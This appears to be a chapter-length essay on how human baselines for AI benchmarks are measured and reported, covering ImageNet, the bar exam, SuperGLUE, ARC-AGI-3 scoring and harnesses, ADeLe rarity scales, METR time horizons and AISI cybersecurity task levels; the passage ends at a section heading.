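Most definitions and forecasts of human-level AI assume that human performance is known, but often nobody has measured it carefully. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, calls the field's approach to human accuracy "rather casual". One of its examples is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that programs sort into categories, including breeds of dog. The usual figure for human error on ImageNet, 5.1 per cent, comes from one person who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. In 2015 researchers cited that figure when they announced that their model was the first to surpass human-level performance. Without the dog categories, the best human labeller's error falls below 1.3 per cent, so the threshold depended largely on one person's knowledge of dog breeds.

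### How to measure human performance

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) adapts the methods of experimental psychology to comparisons between people and machines. A careful tester chooses a population, recruits people from it, gives them the same task as the machine, sets their pay and time, picks a statistic to represent human performance, and reports how uncertain it is. A different choice at any of these steps can change whether people or the machine appear to perform better.

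The choice of people to test should depend on the claim being made. Cowley and colleagues allow for novices, experts or a mixture, depending on what the tester wants to know, and would exclude members of the research team. The choice of comparison group changed GPT-4's ranking on the bar exam, which American law graduates take to qualify as lawyers. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10 per cent of test takers. Eric Martínez, in a 2024 article re-evaluating the result, pointed out that this percentile resembled figures for February sittings in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July, so February candidates score lower than candidates in general. Martínez put the same GPT-4 answers at about the 62nd percentile of first-time test takers and about the 48th percentile of those who passed. A client deciding whether to trust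 GPT-4 with legal work would want the comparison with people who passed, since the others cannot practise.

Recruitment determines how closely the sample resembles the population. Many researchers recruit quickly through websites where people do small tasks for pay, but these workers may be distracted. Cowley and colleagues recommend including questions with obvious answers to catch this, and running a small pilot to check that people understand the task and that the pay is fair. The sample also has to be large enough. The ImageNet labeller's 5.1 per cent error rate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4.0 to 6.2 per cent, but this accounts only for chance in which images were selected, because variation between people can't be estimated from one labeller.

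People and machines should face the same questions. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) checked whether they did on SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests. The best programs had outscored people on six of them. The programs answered every question, but people answered only 300 of 1,400 on one test and 100, or 3 per cent of the total, on another. People scored 89 per cent on those 100 questions, with a margin of error of about six points either way. The best program listed was 3.4 points ahead, which is within that margin.

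Results also depend on who judges and how much text they see at once. In 2018 Microsoft researchers claimed that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers who judged one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison that year with professional translators, who favoured the human translations more strongly when they read whole documents than when they read isolated sentences. Reading a whole document can reveal errors that are invisible in a single sentence, such as a company's name changing from one sentence to the next. Toral and colleagues, also in 2018, found that expert translators saw a wider gap between human and machine translation than non-experts did. The original claim held when less expert raters judged single sentences, but most people who need news translated want whole articles.

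A fair test also avoids penalising people for limits it is not meant to measure. Cowley and colleagues advise researchers comparing how well people and programs find objects in pictures to restrict how much participants must remember, because otherwise poor memory will look like poor vision. The same principle applies to machines, and it mattered in the dispute over Astra's scores.

Pay and time affect how hard people try on a test. The people who took the tests for SuperGLUE's human scores earned from 3.60 to 23.75 dollars an hour, according to Declerck and colleagues, and the rate for one of the tests is unknown. On that test, people got 18.2 per cent of a set of two-way choices wrong. Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay explains some of the low human scores, but they have no experiment that varies pay while keeping the questions the same.

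The tester also has to turn many people's answers into one number. SuperGLUE used an average on one test and majority votes on most of the others. Suppose five people each answer 80 per cent of two-choice questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their average is 80 per cent, but their majority vote is right 94 per cent of the time, so a program that scores 90 per cent beats the average but not the vote. Real people tend to get the same questions wrong, so voting usually raises the score by less than this, but it still measures the group's combined judgement rather than a typical person's accuracy.

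When people disagree with a test's answer key, the key is sometimes wrong. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations. On average, their answers matched the official ones 69.7 per cent of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they matched only 45 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. One remark that the key labels "unsupportive" got an average rating of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. Participants answered with sliders instead of the usual multiple choice, which may account for some of the disagreement. A model could beat people on a test with a flawed key by learning the habits of the key's writer. Ying and colleagues also distinguish human-level performance, which means scoring as well as people, from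 human-like performance, which means giving similar answers, making similar mistakes and being unsure about the same things.

### Reporting the result

Readers can check these choices only if the tester discloses them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons. They wrote it for one field but expect most of it to carry over to others. For the human side of a test, it asks for the following:

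| Item | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the tester recruited them, including likely sources of bias |
| Score | A suitable summary statistic | Its uncertainty, the reason for choosing it, and any differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and any problems |
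| If no people took the test | The reason, and another point of comparison | Supporting details, and the main uncertainties in the substitute |

The standard covers only reporting, so a tester who used three unmotivated volunteers and disclosed it could still get full credit. But the disclosure would let readers discount the result. McCaslin and colleagues note that poorly motivated participants make the human score too low, which in safety testing makes a model look more dangerous than it is.

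Their sample answer, which uses invented data, shows why the minimum a reader should expect includes uncertainty. Fifteen experts average 62 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 51.7 to 72.3, and a model averages 47.3 per cent, with an interval of 42.1 to 52.5. The experts appear to lead by 15 points, but combining the two intervals gives a plausible range of about 3 to 26 points, so the model could be almost level with the experts or far behind.

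Developers do not yet report this consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. Developers were especially weak at giving sample questions and describing in detail how they prompted and equipped their models.

### The people who played ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 has some of the most detailed human data of any AI benchmark. It consists of 135 short games on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the aim by making moves and watching what happens. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games, keeps 55 semi-private for testing commercial models, and keeps the other 55 fully private for its competition.

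ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. The organisation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports 486 people and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game. In a 90-minute session, a person typically got through about nine games, with one attempt at each. Staff suggested moving on after 20 minutes on a game and ended the attempt after 30. Participants received 115 to 140 dollars, plus 5 dollars for each game they solved. Nobody told them that the games were related to AI.

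ARC Prize used a far better procedure than the one behind ImageNet's 5.1 per cent. It chose a clear population, paid people properly, gave them much the same instructions as the models and published 342 complete replays. But it did not try to balance the sample, and people who can spend 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco may not resemble adults elsewhere.

The bonus also led some participants to rush through the games and give up on hard ones to look for easy ones. ARC Prize reasonably excluded their sessions, but this also removed failures from the data. Low effort may have affected some of the remaining attempts too. Half of the unsuccessful ones ended within 5.9 minutes, long before the time limit, so many people seem to have given up early, perhaps because another 5 dollars wasn't worth another quarter of an hour to them.

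### From moves to a score

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many moves a player needs, because someone who understands a game quickly wastes fewer of them. For each level that an AI system finishes, ARC Prize calculates

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h$ is the human baseline for that level. If the baseline is 10 actions and the AI took 100, it scores $(10/100)^2$, or 1 per cent, before any other rules apply. If it took 20, it scores 25 per cent. Without the square, the second system would get half marks for taking twice as many moves as a person, which ARC Prize considers too generous to trial and error.

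The score counts only moves that affect the game, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them without penalty. To limit the expense, ARC Prize stops a model once it has made five times the baseline number of moves on a level. The lowest score for a finished level is therefore 4 per cent in practice, and the system that needed 100 moves would score zero.

The levels then carry weights equal to their numbers, so the fifth level of a game counts five times as much as the first. Take a five-level game in which an AI matches the baseline on levels 1 to 3, needs twice as many moves on level 4 and never finishes level 5. Its score is

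$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + (4 \times 0.25)}{15} = 47\%$$

A system's score on a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it finished, however efficiently it played them. The overall result is the average across games. Each level's score is capped at 115 per cent, which lets a strong performance on one level make up for a slightly weak one on another. A system that scores 115 per cent on each of levels 1 to 4 could use 19 per cent more moves than the baseline on level 5 and still score 100 per cent for the game. The paper's printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132 per cent, but its text and the documentation both give 115.

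The result depends on whose moves set the baseline. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of about ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median player on each level because it had found a level where an early choice, made before the player could know better, ruled out the shortest solution. A lucky player could therefore set a baseline that good reasoning alone would not reach. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for each level from 100 to 115 per cent.

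An AI's score can change greatly depending on which person it is compared with. If an AI takes 40 actions on a level where the second-best person took 10 and the median person took 20, it scores 6.25 per cent against the second-best person and 25 per cent against the median person.

ARC Prize nevertheless reported that the two changes together raised scores by only about 0.5 percentage points. The effect was small because the models of the time finished very few levels, and an unfinished level scores zero whatever the baseline. For a system that finishes most levels, the same change of baseline could add many points. Claude Opus 4.6's published score rose from 0.25 to 0.50 per cent, which moved it ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while GPT-5.4's fell from 0.26 to 0.20 per cent. A more lenient baseline cannot lower a score, so something else must also have changed between the two tables.

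### What "humans solve 100 per cent" means

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. It included only games that met this condition, so the figure could not have been lower. If ten people test a game that only one person in five can solve, the game has a 62 per cent chance of meeting the condition.

Individual people did much worse. In ARC Prize's table of the 25 public games, people solved the whole game in 145 of 342 plays, or about 42 per cent. All ten people who played one game finished it, while two of the 14 who played another did. People probably did worse on the 110 private games, which the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes as significantly more difficult.

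The median baseline leaves out these failures because it counts only people who finished the level. In one public game, four of 11 players finished the last level. When the number of finishers is even, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two, in this case the third-fastest player. That "median" player did better than eight of the 11 people who tried the game. The selection is strongest on the final levels, which also carry the most weight.

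By a rough calculation from the same table, participants' average score across the 25 public games was at most about 64 per cent. In the game labelled ft09, for example, four of the ten players finished all six levels, one finished three, two finished two, one finished one and two finished none. Even if they had all matched the baseline on every level they completed, their average score would have been 46 per cent. The 64 per cent figure averages such estimates for all 25 games, assuming the best possible result wherever the table omits one. The real average must be lower, since many of the finishers were slower than the baseline. A system that scores 100 per cent has therefore done much better than the average member of the public who took the test.

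ARC-AGI-2, the earlier set of puzzles, had the same gap between the group and the individual. More than 400 people helped calibrate it, and ARC Prize reported scores of 100 per cent for the human panel and 60 per cent for the average person. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, lists Claude Opus 4.6's 68.8 per cent as the best score obtained under rigorous conditions by early 2026. An article could truthfully have described that score as about nine points above people or about 31 points below them. The panel's score pools many people's successes, so the closest AI equivalent would count a puzzle as solved when any two of several models solved it.

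### One model with two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private games with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

The harnesses differ in what information the model keeps between moves. A game can take hundreds of moves, and the software sends the model a new request for each one. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record of a long game so that it still fits in a request. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

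| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points to the bottom row. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points more in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Constantin also criticises the widely shared post-launch comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not, so the two figures come from different tests.

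This evidence does not fully support the headline. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent, so the model was much better even with the software held constant. Running Sol in the same adapter would show how much of the remaining gain any model could get from better memory.

In the Standard column, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning, which also suggests that memory matters. This may be because a model with reasoning switched off does its working in the visible reply, where the results carry over to later moves, whereas hidden reasoning disappears after each move. If so, the Standard harness partly measures how well a model records information it will need later.

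A fair comparison with people's scores depends on which harness the model uses. ARC Prize gives two reasons for using the Standard harness. It treats every developer's model alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had warned in April that a harness can contain its designers' intelligence. With a harness that researchers had built using a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game; without it, the model scored zero. On a different game, it scored zero with or without that harness. The members of the public who came to the test centre had no such help.

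That warning applies less to the Provider Adapter. According to ARC Prize, the adapter stores and condenses the model's own work and contains no strategies for the games. It also worked on games OpenAI had not seen. The April paper predicted that the most general ideas from harness research would end up inside commercial models.

The main argument for the adapter is that people do not lose their train of thought after every move. A person playing under the Standard harness would forget everything between moves and have to rely on notes. The games are meant to test exploring, working out rules, choosing goals and planning. A test of those abilities should not depend on an unrelated memory limit, by the principle that Cowley and colleagues apply to people.

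But the adapter does not reproduce the conditions of the human test either. Participants had no scratch pad, while Astra could keep exact coordinates and lists of planned moves in both harnesses. In a third set-up, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. It built maze solvers and planners for individual games, and ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Testing a new group of people with pen and paper would show how much written notes help them.

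The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers, since only the model changes. The adapter gives a closer comparison between Astra and people, because people rely on continuous memory when they play. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed people in efficiency on these games, but did not claim that it was AGI.

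Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the 55 semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones. The average participant could have scored no more than about 64 per cent on the public games, so 100 per cent does not represent an ordinary person. Astra's lower score therefore does not show that it was worse than the people tested. A direct comparison would need the human results for the same 55 games.

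People have a clearer advantage on cost. The adapter run that scored 99.9 per cent cost 18,817 dollars, or about 342 dollars a game, and the best Standard run cost about 475. ARC Prize paid its participants roughly 13 dollars per game attempted, before bonuses. It also calculates that the energy a brain uses per game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity, but employers have to pay for a person's time, so the 13 dollars is more useful to them. By that measure, Astra could match people at these games "at any cost", in AI Impacts' phrase, but not yet "at human cost".

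## Turning scores into units of human ability

Astra's score of 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 comes from 55 particular games. If ARC Prize replaced half of them with easier ones, the same model would score higher. People's scores depend on the questions in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests AI models, gave its chemistry and biology questions to people with doctorates or similar experience. They averaged 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). This gap doesn't show that chemists know their subject better than biologists do, because the chemistry questions may have been easier.

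Dividing a model's score by the experts' score gives a ratio that depends on how hard the questions are. In biology, the best models of 2025 scored up to about 61 per cent against the experts' 38, a lead of 60 per cent by this measure. If the experts had scored 80 per cent on an easier set of questions, even a perfect model would have been only 25 per cent ahead.

A level of ability should mean the same thing when the test questions change. One approach is to first rate each task's difficulty in a unit based on people, then find how difficult a task the system can do. Researchers have tried three such units: how few people can do the task, how long it takes a skilled person, and how much experience it requires.

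### How rare success is

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a set of graded questions. A language model follows written rubrics to rate each question's demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Ratings run from 0 to above 5. The first version covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). A question's ratings do not depend on which benchmark it appears in, so a level means the same thing across benchmarks, though harder ones contain more high-level questions. Zhou and colleagues also use the ratings to predict whether a model will succeed on questions it has not seen.

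The rubrics describe what a question requires, and a further step ties them to people. As a rule of thumb, each level was meant to be about ten times rarer than the one below it. Romero and colleagues tested that assumption, defining a level as

$$L = -\log_B p$$

where $p$ is the share of the world's people who would succeed under similar exam conditions and $B$ is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. Each step up makes success $B$ times rarer.

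No one has given such questions to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate $p$ from existing test results. In one question from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, students use a formula relating a man's steps per minute to the length of his pace to work out how fast a man with a pace of 0.80 metres is walking. Nineteen per cent of the PISA sample got it right. Romero and colleagues described the students to the models and asked what percentage of all people would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, health and how much adults forget.

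To find the base for each scale, they kept only the questions on which that scale's demand was at least as high as any other, so that a hard vocabulary question would not count as evidence about spatial reasoning. They then averaged the estimated difficulty at each level and drew a straight line through the averages. A steeper line meant a larger base, and the bases differed greatly between scales.

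| Scale | Fitted base | Level 3 means success by about |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of work | 32 | 1 person in 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 5,100 |
| ADeLe's original assumption | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 | 1 in 4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 2 |

The last column is the base raised to the third power. A system rated at level 3 for both volume and knowledge would look equally advanced in the two, but by this conversion level 3 is about 250 times rarer among people for volume than for knowledge. The conversion is rough because it uses only the slopes of the fitted lines, which also start at different heights. Reading the difficulty directly off the lines gives a ratio of only about ten. The original levels are not comparable across scales by either method, but the size of the correction is uncertain.

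#### How good the estimates are

Romero and colleagues checked the language models on groups whose results they already knew. They gave a model the success rate of a subgroup, such as the younger participants, and asked it for the rate in the whole sample. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, and 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science.

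A simpler method, which assumes that the whole sample did exactly as well as the subgroup, had an average error of about 7 points on ICAR and 13 on TIMSS. The language models roughly halved the error on ICAR but made little or no improvement on TIMSS, where they were also worse at ordering the questions by difficulty. Their ordering was moderately good for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia. It was almost unrelated to the real order for a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, which an estimate for the whole world also has to cover.

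The check also covers only the step from part of a sample to the whole sample. The step from a sample to humanity has no known right answer to check against, and the language models' estimates differ. On the TIMSS questions, one model's estimates for the world differed from the students' results by 9 points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45. Romero and colleagues count the first model as the accurate one, but closeness to the students' results does not prove accuracy, because the world's population should not match a sample of schoolchildren.

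Errors of a few percentage points also matter more at higher levels. If half of all people can answer a question and the estimate is 53 per cent, the level hardly changes. If 1 per cent can answer it and the estimate is 4 per cent, the level on a base-10 scale falls from 2 to 1.4. At level 4, where one person in 10,000 succeeds, an error of 3 points is 300 times the quantity being estimated. Data are also scarcest at high levels, because tests written for schoolchildren and the general public contain few very hard questions.

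Some of the scales barely work yet. The spatial reasoning scale is so flat that one person in three would be able to do a level 5 task. On the social cognition scale, questions rated as more demanding turn out to be easier. Romero and colleagues attribute this to a lack of examples at levels 3 and 4, and suggest writing harder questions for the flat scales.

The world's population, as a reference group, includes even babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that AI can match it more easily than it can match healthy, educated adults. They treat the choice as a way to fix the scale, and testers can then place any group on that scale, such as nurses or university graduates.

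Rarity scales also have an upper limit. With about eight billion people alive, a task that only one of them can do is at level 9.9 on a base-10 scale. If nobody can do it, $p$ is zero and the formula gives no finite level. Percentile schemes have the same limit, though rarity scales distinguish much more finely among the top one per cent of people.

### How long the work takes a person

ADeLe's volume scale follows the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need for a task. METR uses human working time as the unit for its whole result. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. The model's own working time doesn't count, so a model with a one-hour horizon might finish an hour-long task in four minutes or in three hours.

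Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks. Choosing which of four files is a shell script, a kind of small program, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and rewriting a tool that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster takes eight hours. Each model tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts as successes or failures. METR then fits this formula to the results:

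$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

If a task's human time equals the horizon, $t/h$ is 1 and the chance of success is one half. For an 80 per cent chance, $(t/h)^{\beta}$ has to be one quarter, so

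$$t_{80} = h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$$

A model whose success falls slowly with length (a low $\beta$) has an 80 per cent horizon far below its 50 per cent one.

#### One model, several horizons

On METR's first set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, so a headline could report the same results as half a day's work or half an hour's. The two horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.58, which gives a 95 per cent horizon of about two minutes. This last figure is only illustrative, because Kwa and colleagues say they have too little data to measure horizons at such high success rates.

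The gap between the two horizons also differs between models. In the original paper, the 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones, but for Opus 4.5 the 80 per cent horizon is almost eleven times shorter. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives about 55 and 20 minutes for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference of less than three times. By these numbers, Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon is about five times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while its 80 per cent horizon is only about a third longer. Comparisons between figures from different dates are approximate because METR revised its analysis in early 2026.

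*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes its title from radioactive decay. If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate would halve each time the task grew by $h$, its 50 per cent horizon, and its 80 per cent horizon would be 32 per cent of $h$. That predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 18 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to the reported 20. For Opus 4.5 it predicts 93 minutes, more than three times the actual figure, so Opus 4.5 must be failing at some fairly short tasks for reasons other than their length.

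A 50 per cent horizon mostly means that a model succeeds at half of the tasks of that length, rather than at half of its attempts on each task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of METR's data published in October, reports that in 83 per cent of cases a model either succeeded every time it tried a given task or failed every time, compared with about 60 per cent if the attempts had been independent. A user who retries a failed task will therefore often get the same result, and the time a task takes a human is not enough to predict which tasks the model will fail.

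#### Where the human times come from

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The people were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with an average of about five years' experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If two people took 30 minutes and two hours, the geometric mean is one hour, while the ordinary average is 75 minutes.

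People succeeded in 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks, or about half. As in the ARC-AGI-3 baseline, the human times exclude failed attempts, so a time of four hours describes only people who completed the task. A 50 per cent success rate is a better result for a model than it sounds, because skilled people did about as well on these tasks overall.

Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to time. Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) announced in January, increased the total number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Timing four people on each of the other 26 would take at least 832 hours, and some of those people would fail. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 per cent of the times across the whole set come from an expert's judgement. Measured times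 are scarcest for the long tasks, which determine the time horizons of the strongest models.

The extra tasks made the estimates more precise, but the uncertainty remained large. Opus 4.5's 50 per cent horizon became 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 per cent, and that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A horizon depends less on the mix of tasks than a raw score does, because its formula accounts for how long each task takes, but tasks of equal length can still be easier or harder for a model.

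The human times also depend on what people already know. Kwa and colleagues timed both outside contractors and the staff who maintained the code on a few real software problems from METR's own work. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times and were lower than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held elsewhere, Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would correspond to 16 to 58 minutes of work for someone who knew the code. A company deciding whether to delegate its engineers' work needs this shorter estimate, while one that usually hires freelancers for short projects could use the original horizon.

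#### Whether time measures difficulty

An extra hour of human work does not always make a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 models with a flexible curve relating task length to difficulty. The curve was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so the longer tasks in this range were hardly more difficult for AI than the shorter ones. A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller improvement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. On groups of tasks left out of the fitting, their predictions were better than the standard method's on all 12 measures they used.

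Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that was not expressed in minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the pair's corrected horizons did. METR's figures therefore seem to be a good measure of which models are stronger on these tasks and by how much. Reading the figures as minutes requires caution, especially for models in the flat region.

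Human time may not work as a unit of AI ability outside software. METR found a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and a 2026 study that Nguyen and Fithian cite found that human time predicted little about AI success across a broad range of paid tasks. AI ability is also jagged, and models still fail some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds. METR's own tasks can all be scored automatically by a program, and developers can most easily train models on that kind of work. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, even when the human time was the same.

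Each new field also needs its own timing study. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a much cheaper method, which predicts human times from the performance of models. The method relies on tasks that take people longer also being harder for AI, which is not the case in the flat region.

#### When the tasks run out

To find a 50 per cent horizon, testers need tasks that the model often fails. METR's software tasks include few that the latest models often fail, and in a February progress report METR (2026) called even the larger set nearly saturated. Horizon estimates then depend more on how analysts process the results. METR (2026) noted in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and changed those of earlier models less. Nguyen and Fithian's version of the chart ends in May 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

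AISI reached the same limit in cybersecurity, where it calculates horizons at 80 per cent success. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks and that only six tasks last eight hours or more. AISI caps each model at 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six long tasks under this cap, and on all six without it. AISI says that success rates without the cap are too high to calculate a horizon. The cap keeps results comparable over time, but the resulting horizon understates what the model could do with more tokens.

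### How much experience the task requires

AISI also sorts its cybersecurity tasks into four levels, according to the skill and experience a person would need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives the following breakdown for a set of 70:

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little cybersecurity | 18 |
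| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in self-contained systems, for example by breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. A task's level depends on a judgement about what the task requires, not on the success rate of people with that many years of experience, so "apprentice level" does not mean that half of all apprentices would succeed. The boundaries are also imprecise. AISI equated apprentice level with less than a year of experience in its December 2025 report, whereas the July 2026 breakdown starts it at about one year.

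"Expert-level" describes a task, but readers can easily take it to describe the system. AISI reported that in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. In the third quarter of that year, the best models still failed half of the apprentice-level tasks on average. Few people with ten years' experience would have such an uneven record. There are only eight expert tasks, so each is worth 12.5 percentage points of the score at that level, and two successes could come from the same narrow speciality.

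Completing separate tasks is different from carrying out an attack. In the same 2025 report, models had low success rates on the second and third stages of an attack on a simulated network, although AISI rated both stages as apprentice-level. By May 2026, however, GPT-5.5 had completed a different 32-step simulated attack in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no defenders, so the result still falls short of what an expert does against a company with a security team.

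Years of experience are easy to understand, and they are more informative than hours for judging misuse because they give some idea of how few people could already do the task without AI. But the levels are a coarse measure of progress. There are only four, a task needing four years falls in the same level as one needing nine, and there is no higher level for systems that improve beyond ten years.

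### What each unit can support

The three units can rank the same tasks in different orders. Copying 3,000 figures from a clearly printed ledger could take a working day, but most literate adults could do it with no special experience. Spotting a subtle flaw in an encryption scheme might take a specialist ten minutes, but almost nobody else could do it in any amount of time. The first task is far harder when measured by working time, while the second is far harder when measured by rarity or experience.

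| Unit | Example of a claim it can support | What the claim has to specify | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity | "It answers reasoning questions that one person in 1,000 can answer" | The ability, the base and the population | Where success is too rare to estimate, or no one succeeds |
| Working time | "It completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person five hours" | The success rate, the tasks and how well people knew the work | Where too few tasks defeat the model, or time does not predict difficulty |
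| Experience | "It completed three of eight tasks that usually need ten years' experience" | The number of tasks, attempts and successes | Above the top level, or where the work involves more than separate tasks |

Rarity is the only one of the three designed to compare a system's different abilities, since it gives each ability its own level. It is also the least ready for use, because language models estimated its numbers for the general population. Working time has the best measurements and suits decisions about delegating work, provided the success rate matches what the work requires. For example, an 80 per cent horizon overstates what can be delegated if one failure in five would be a disaster.

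Testers can attach more than one unit to the same task, although no formula converts one unit into another. AISI already does this in cybersecurity, where its tasks have both an estimated time and an experience level. A result such as "succeeded on tasks that take an expert half an hour and usually need ten years' experience" is harder to misread than either number alone. Adding the share of experts who succeeded would improve it.

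## Labelling a level when the evidence is uncertain

Measurements of AI systems have a margin of error, but whoever labels a system has to say whether it has reached a level. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the 50 per cent time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, between 8.5 and 55 hours of skilled human work, which is from about one working day to more than a working week. Which end of the range to use depends on what the label is for and on how much of the uncertainty the range includes.

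### Where the uncertainty comes from

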